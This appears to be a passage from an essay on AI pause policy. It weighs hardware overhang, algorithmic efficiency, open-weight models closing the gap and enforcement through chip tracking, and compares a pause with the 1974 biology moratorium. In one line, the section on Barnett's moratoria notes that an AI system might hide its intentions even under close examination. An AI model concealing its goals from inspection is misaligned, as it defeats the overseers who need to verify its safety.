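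The small gains from heritable editing probably explain much of the restraint, though perhaps not all of it. Many people oppose the practice because they fear a world of genetic haves and have-nots, and they would presumably oppose it more strongly if it worked well. A better test of this explanation will come as the technique improves, and it may have begun. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2025 that Preventive, a new American company, had raised $30 million to study how to edit embryos safely. In November 2026 a national dialogue in Pretoria considered whether South Africa should ever allow heritable editing.

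Heninger replies to the sceptics with examples of technologies that had larger rewards. American regulators made new nuclear plants so expensive that construction almost stopped for decades, and Heninger thinks this probably slowed economic growth. Reactor research suffered worldwide, and countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. Heninger argues that innovation tends to cluster in a few cities, and that a cluster destroyed by regulation seldom re-forms abroad. Other countries find it much easier to copy a technology than to invent one.

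Nuclear power shows that a country can give up a lot of money, but utilities could burn coal and gas instead, and no government feared losing a war because its rival had more reactors. Heninger also argued that policymakers could not tell the promised benefits of AI from the usual hype. This was plausible in 2023 but is much less so after the advances of 2026. The point about copying remains more plausible. If the leading American companies stopped, Chinese developers, who are some months behind, would lose the work they learn from and might slow down, but they would not have to stop.

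### The slowdown calls and the US-China talks

In 2026 the heads of competing AI companies asked for a kind of restraint that Ng had thought competition would rule out. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

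In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require frontier developers to assess risks, admit outside evaluators and submit to outside testing. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so even this plan is more limited than the pause letter's proposal.

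The biologists of 1974 themselves gave up the experiments and asked others to join them. The company heads asked for rules that would bind everyone at once, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. Their behaviour is what one would expect either from people who would slow down if their rivals did or from people who wanted credit for caution without giving anything up.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took the second view and called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves, as Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. Critics would have said much the same of Berg's committee if they had known about the patent. The containment rules were sensible anyway, so a suspicious motive does not settle whether Amodei's rules would be sensible, though it does make them harder to pass.

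Jensen Huang of Nvidia attributes the incidents so far to poor containment and doubts that a slowdown is necessary. He too has an interest in the answer, because Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train their models. Governments will find it hard to believe in a shared danger while industry leaders such as Huang and Amodei disagree about it, which is roughly what Belrose predicted.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on very little so far. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details,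 while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that no written statement from the talks contained that promise.

None of these steps limits what either country may train. The incident channel may still be useful, since the Soviet Union and the United States misjudged each other's weapons programmes partly because they lacked reliable information.

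## Computing power, open models and how long an AI pause would last

Even if companies and governments agreed to stop training AI models, engineers would keep improving chips and researchers would keep finding ways to train models with fewer of them. The halt would therefore be less complete than the one in 1974, which required little more than biologists giving up certain experiments. In the 2023 forum debate, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett argued that these improvements would make an AI pause dangerous to end and, after some years, very hard to enforce.

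### The hardware overhang

Most pause proposals, including the pause letter, would stop the training of large models but leave hardware alone, which is politically harder to restrict because so many businesses, scientists and gamers use the same processors. Belrose noted that between 2006 and 2021 the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If a pause of either length ended abruptly, a company could immediately train a model with 16 or 256 times as much computation as before on the same budget, which Belrose called a hardware overhang.

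Belrose worried that a long pause would be followed by a sudden jump in capability. When each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can find its faults and use tested models to help correct the next one. After such a jump, they would have no intermediate models to learn from.

Chips have improved faster since then. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which would amount to about a 54-fold increase over ten years. But it also shows that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year at the frontier since 2020, mostly because companies use more chips for longer. At that pace, a 16-fold increase takes about 21 months and a 54-fold increase about two and a half years. So over a ten-year pause, better chips alone would raise computing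 power by as much as the industry now raises it in two or three years. Over the six months the pause letter asked for, they would add about 22%.

The real jump could be larger, because companies might have saved money for chips, and better training methods would take effect at the same time. Even so, the overhang is a weak objection to a six-month pause, though it is a serious one if the pause lasts many years.

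The overhang argument also depends on almost everyone obeying the pause, which Belrose did not expect. The full overhang builds up only if the halt is worldwide. If AI kept improving elsewhere, other countries would build the intermediate models, and the companies that had paused would mostly be catching up when they resumed.

Governments could also end a pause in stages, for example by raising a limit on training compute a little each year. The biologists ended theirs this way, resuming work under strict rules that they relaxed from 1979. Belrose doubted that governments would manage it, and expected the end date to become a culture-war issue and rivals outside the pause to force a rushed finish. Even a staged end would give developers new computing power faster than they would have gained it without a pause.

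### How fast a ban would wear away

Matthew Barnett was more concerned with what would happen during a long pause. He imagined an international ban that raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, to 11 times its original level. Prices would have to halve about 3.46 times to cancel that increase (2^3.46 ≈ 11). The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so at that rate, progress in chips would undo the ban's effect in about 7 to 10 years.

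Better training methods would undo it much sooner. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, the computation needed for a given performance halved roughly every nine months. If hardware prices also halve every 2.5 years, the cost of training halves about 1.73 times a year (1/0.75 + 1/2.5). At that rate, 3.46 halvings take two years.

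More recent estimates, for language models, vary widely. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses a figure of about threefold a year in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher estimate by tracking the least computation that any model has needed to reach each level of ability. The table combines each estimate with the current 49% annual improvement in chips.

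| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Source of the estimate | Time to cancel an elevenfold rise in hardware costs |
|---|---|---|
| None (better chips only) | | 6 years |
| 3 times | Peter Barnett | 19 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 11 months |
| 60 times | MIRI | 6 months |

The calculation treats a ban as a tax on chips, although most advocates of a pause would forbid large training runs outright. It shows when people could again afford to train a model as good as those that existed when the ban began, but not a better one. Most importantly, it assumes that chip designers and AI researchers would work as fast during the ban as before. Chip designers might slow down, since AI companies pay for much of their work and would presumably order fewer chips if they could not train new models.

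It is harder to say whether software research would slow down. Matthew Barnett thought it would not, because most improvements come from small experiments and ideas anyone can read online. Peter Barnett tested a similar claim by listing 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimating how much computation each required. Researchers could still have made about half of them with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no computation.

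That is decent support for Matthew Barnett, but the study has gaps. It counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and closed companies' secret methods, and it treats minor improvements the same as major ones. The computation behind a typical improvement has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might hinder research more in future than it would have in the past.

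Ho gives two reasons to expect a larger slowdown. First, much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, some of it generated by other models. Second, some improvements help mainly at large scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If developers could not train larger models, they would miss the larger gains from such improvements and would have no stronger models to generate data for weaker ones.

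A ban would therefore probably slow software research without stopping it. But even if software progress fell to twofold a year, the bottom of Ho's range, it would combine with continued chip improvements to offset an elevenfold rise in cost in a little over two years. Matthew Barnett's figure holds up fairly well against the new evidence as a warning about bans that work by raising prices.

### Open models close behind the frontier

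A pause that bound only the leading companies would face problems even sooner. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

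Open models may be further behind than these figures indicate. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public but eight to ten months where they were private. A developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. Raschka adds that developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

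Still, if only the leading companies had stopped for six months at any point in 2026, open developers would probably have caught up, or nearly caught up, by the end. To prevent this, a pause would have to bind open developers from the first day. It would also have to cover the publication of models, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. There is little sign of either happening. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, advocates open models and welcomed the decision.

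A limit on training compute might not restrict open models either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, nearly four times as many, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index and the original GPT-4 scores 126. If a law had banned training runs larger than GPT-4's in March 2023, it would still have allowed a much better model less than three years later. Belrose had predicted that developers would get around the definition of a frontier model by using fewer resources more efficiently. Moonshot did this without such a law, though it could also learn from larger models that the law would have prevented.

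### Control through chips

Advocates of a pause can answer that it would be easier to enforce in AI than in the biology of 1974, because frontier models depend on hardware that few companies can make. Recombinant DNA work needed enzymes, bacteria and a laboratory bench, and no inspector could have kept track of them all. Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, produces nearly all the leading ones, three companies make most of the fast memory inside them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

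Peter Barnett sets out how governments could use these bottlenecks:

1. They forbid training runs above a certain number of operations.
2. They move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. They follow new chips from the factory, so that only those data centres receive them.
4. Monitoring equipment checks that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training.
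5. They restrict research that would make the limit useless, such as work on training with much less computation.
6. Each country lets the others verify all this.

People could keep using existing models during a pause. If rival governments did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm they were off, but they would then lose the economic benefits of those models.

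*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers further tools, including a register of each chip's owner and location, export licences from an international authority, and chips that can run models but are poor at training them. It concedes that export arrangements are hard to protect against a country that later breaks the agreement. A country that already has a large stock of chips can keep using them without a licence.

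Existing chips would be the hardest part of a pause to enforce. Chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and governments would find those harder to trace than new ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of that year, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Even the lowest figure exceeds what a frontier training run needs, although the chips are presumably scattered among many owners. Huawei, which manufactures outside TSMC's supply chain, made about 6% of the AI chips produced in 2025. Export rules therefore give America far from complete control over Chinese training, and an agreement would need China's cooperation.

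This control also weakens as training takes less computation. If the computation needed for a given model falls threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take 100 in a little over six years. At tenfold a year, that drop will take three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller clusters, eventually ones in office buildings rather than giant data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists existing ways around a limit. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, train it on the output of a stronger model, or adapt a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

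Open weights make that last route available to anyone. Peter Barnett points out that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, so once a dangerous model is public, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, and to start tracking chips now even if they never order a halt.

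Peter Barnett works for an institute that wants AI development stopped, while Matthew Barnett is sceptical of a pause. Both think limits on chips would not hold for long if software research continued. Peter Barnett estimates it would be "more than a few months" before governments needed some restrictions on research.

Peter Barnett and Matthew Barnett differ on how oppressive these measures would be. Peter Barnett suggests keeping track of the fairly small group of researchers who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. Matthew Barnett expected an unprecedented monitoring system and a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech. For a pause of two or three years, Peter Barnett's milder version seems more plausible, since the people and chips that matter are still concentrated. It becomes less plausible with each year that training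 gets cheaper, and monitoring researchers would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Matthew Barnett's two kinds of moratorium

All this suggests that an AI pause would be hard to sustain. Matthew Barnett nevertheless saw a real danger that it would last too long, and based this view partly on biology. He sorted past moratoria into those that were soon lifted and those that became lasting bans.

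The first kind includes the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, the American moratorium on gain-of-function research that began in 2014, and a partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. Barnett's examples of the second kind are the bans on human cloning and germline editing, and the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963. Barnett could not say whether anyone would ever lift these, unless they became impossible to enforce.

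Barnett defined an indefinite pause as legal limits with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, and in 2023 put the chance of one at between 10% and 50%. Governments might write such a pause into law from the start, or regulate so strictly that the effect was the same, as Barnett thought American regulators had done with nuclear power. They might also extend a pause meant to be short. Germany, for example, shut down some of its nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the shutdown became part of a plan to close them all.

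Barnett expected an AI pause to drift the same way, mainly because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If governments demanded proof before lifting the pause, Barnett doubted that developers could supply it in six months, or even in decades. The hardware overhang would grow in the meantime, making it look more dangerous every year to lift the pause. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change would also defend the ban.

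Barnett fears that an AI moratorium would take hold and that AI would follow the precedent of cloning and germline editing too closely, whereas sceptics generally say that AI is too unlike biology for a moratorium to take hold.

The reversal is only partial, because Barnett also thought AI much harder to hold back than cloning. In Barnett's view, ordinary laws and chip controls might be enough to sustain a pause of ten or fifteen years. After a few decades, however, training would be cheap enough for almost anyone, and a country that abandoned the pause could become enormously rich. Barnett tentatively concluded that only a global police state could sustain a pause that long. Such a regime might do lasting harm to institutions and culture even if it later allowed AI. Barnett accepted that such a state would still be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but did not think the evidence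 showed that one was imminent.

The precedents support the fear of drift less than they seem to. The bans on cloning and germline editing have lasted without a police state, probably because so few people stand to gain much by breaking them. Scientists who wanted to use recombinant DNA pressed hard to resume, and AI companies and their customers would press much harder. But the biologists resumed based on estimates of the risks, without waiting for proof of safety. Whether an AI pause ended would depend a good deal on whether governments accepted similar estimates, and Barnett's argument would be strongest if they insisted on proof.

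Zach Stein-Perlman, in the comments on Barnett's essay, agreed that an indefinite pause was the wrong goal but thought the danger of tyranny was very small. People and states would "almost certainly prefer not-pausing to totalitarianism", so they would abandon a pause rather than accept totalitarianism to maintain it. He also thought that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause would come from measures short of an indefinite one. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the twentieth century. These facts show that such governments are common, but they hardly show that the world would unite under one to stop people training AI. Stein-Perlman's argument is stronger, though he also concedes that a pause would eventually end.

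David Manheim, another participant in the debate, objected that Barnett had the wrong kind of pause in mind. He said a pause need not stop all research, and experts could approve particular systems as they found ways to make them safe. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory work that helps people build better power stations. He also thought it foolish to refuse to build a stop button just because it might never be needed. Barnett replied that a moratorium usually means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends, and that he did not object to rules against dangerous AI if people knew how to write them.

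Manheim's proposal resembles the containment rules of 1975 more than the halt that came before them. But he wanted the restrictions to last, and to cover every system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe". The biologists never set themselves such a high standard. If Barnett is right that no developer could meet it for decades, Manheim's selective rules would work in practice much like the indefinite pause that Barnett feared.
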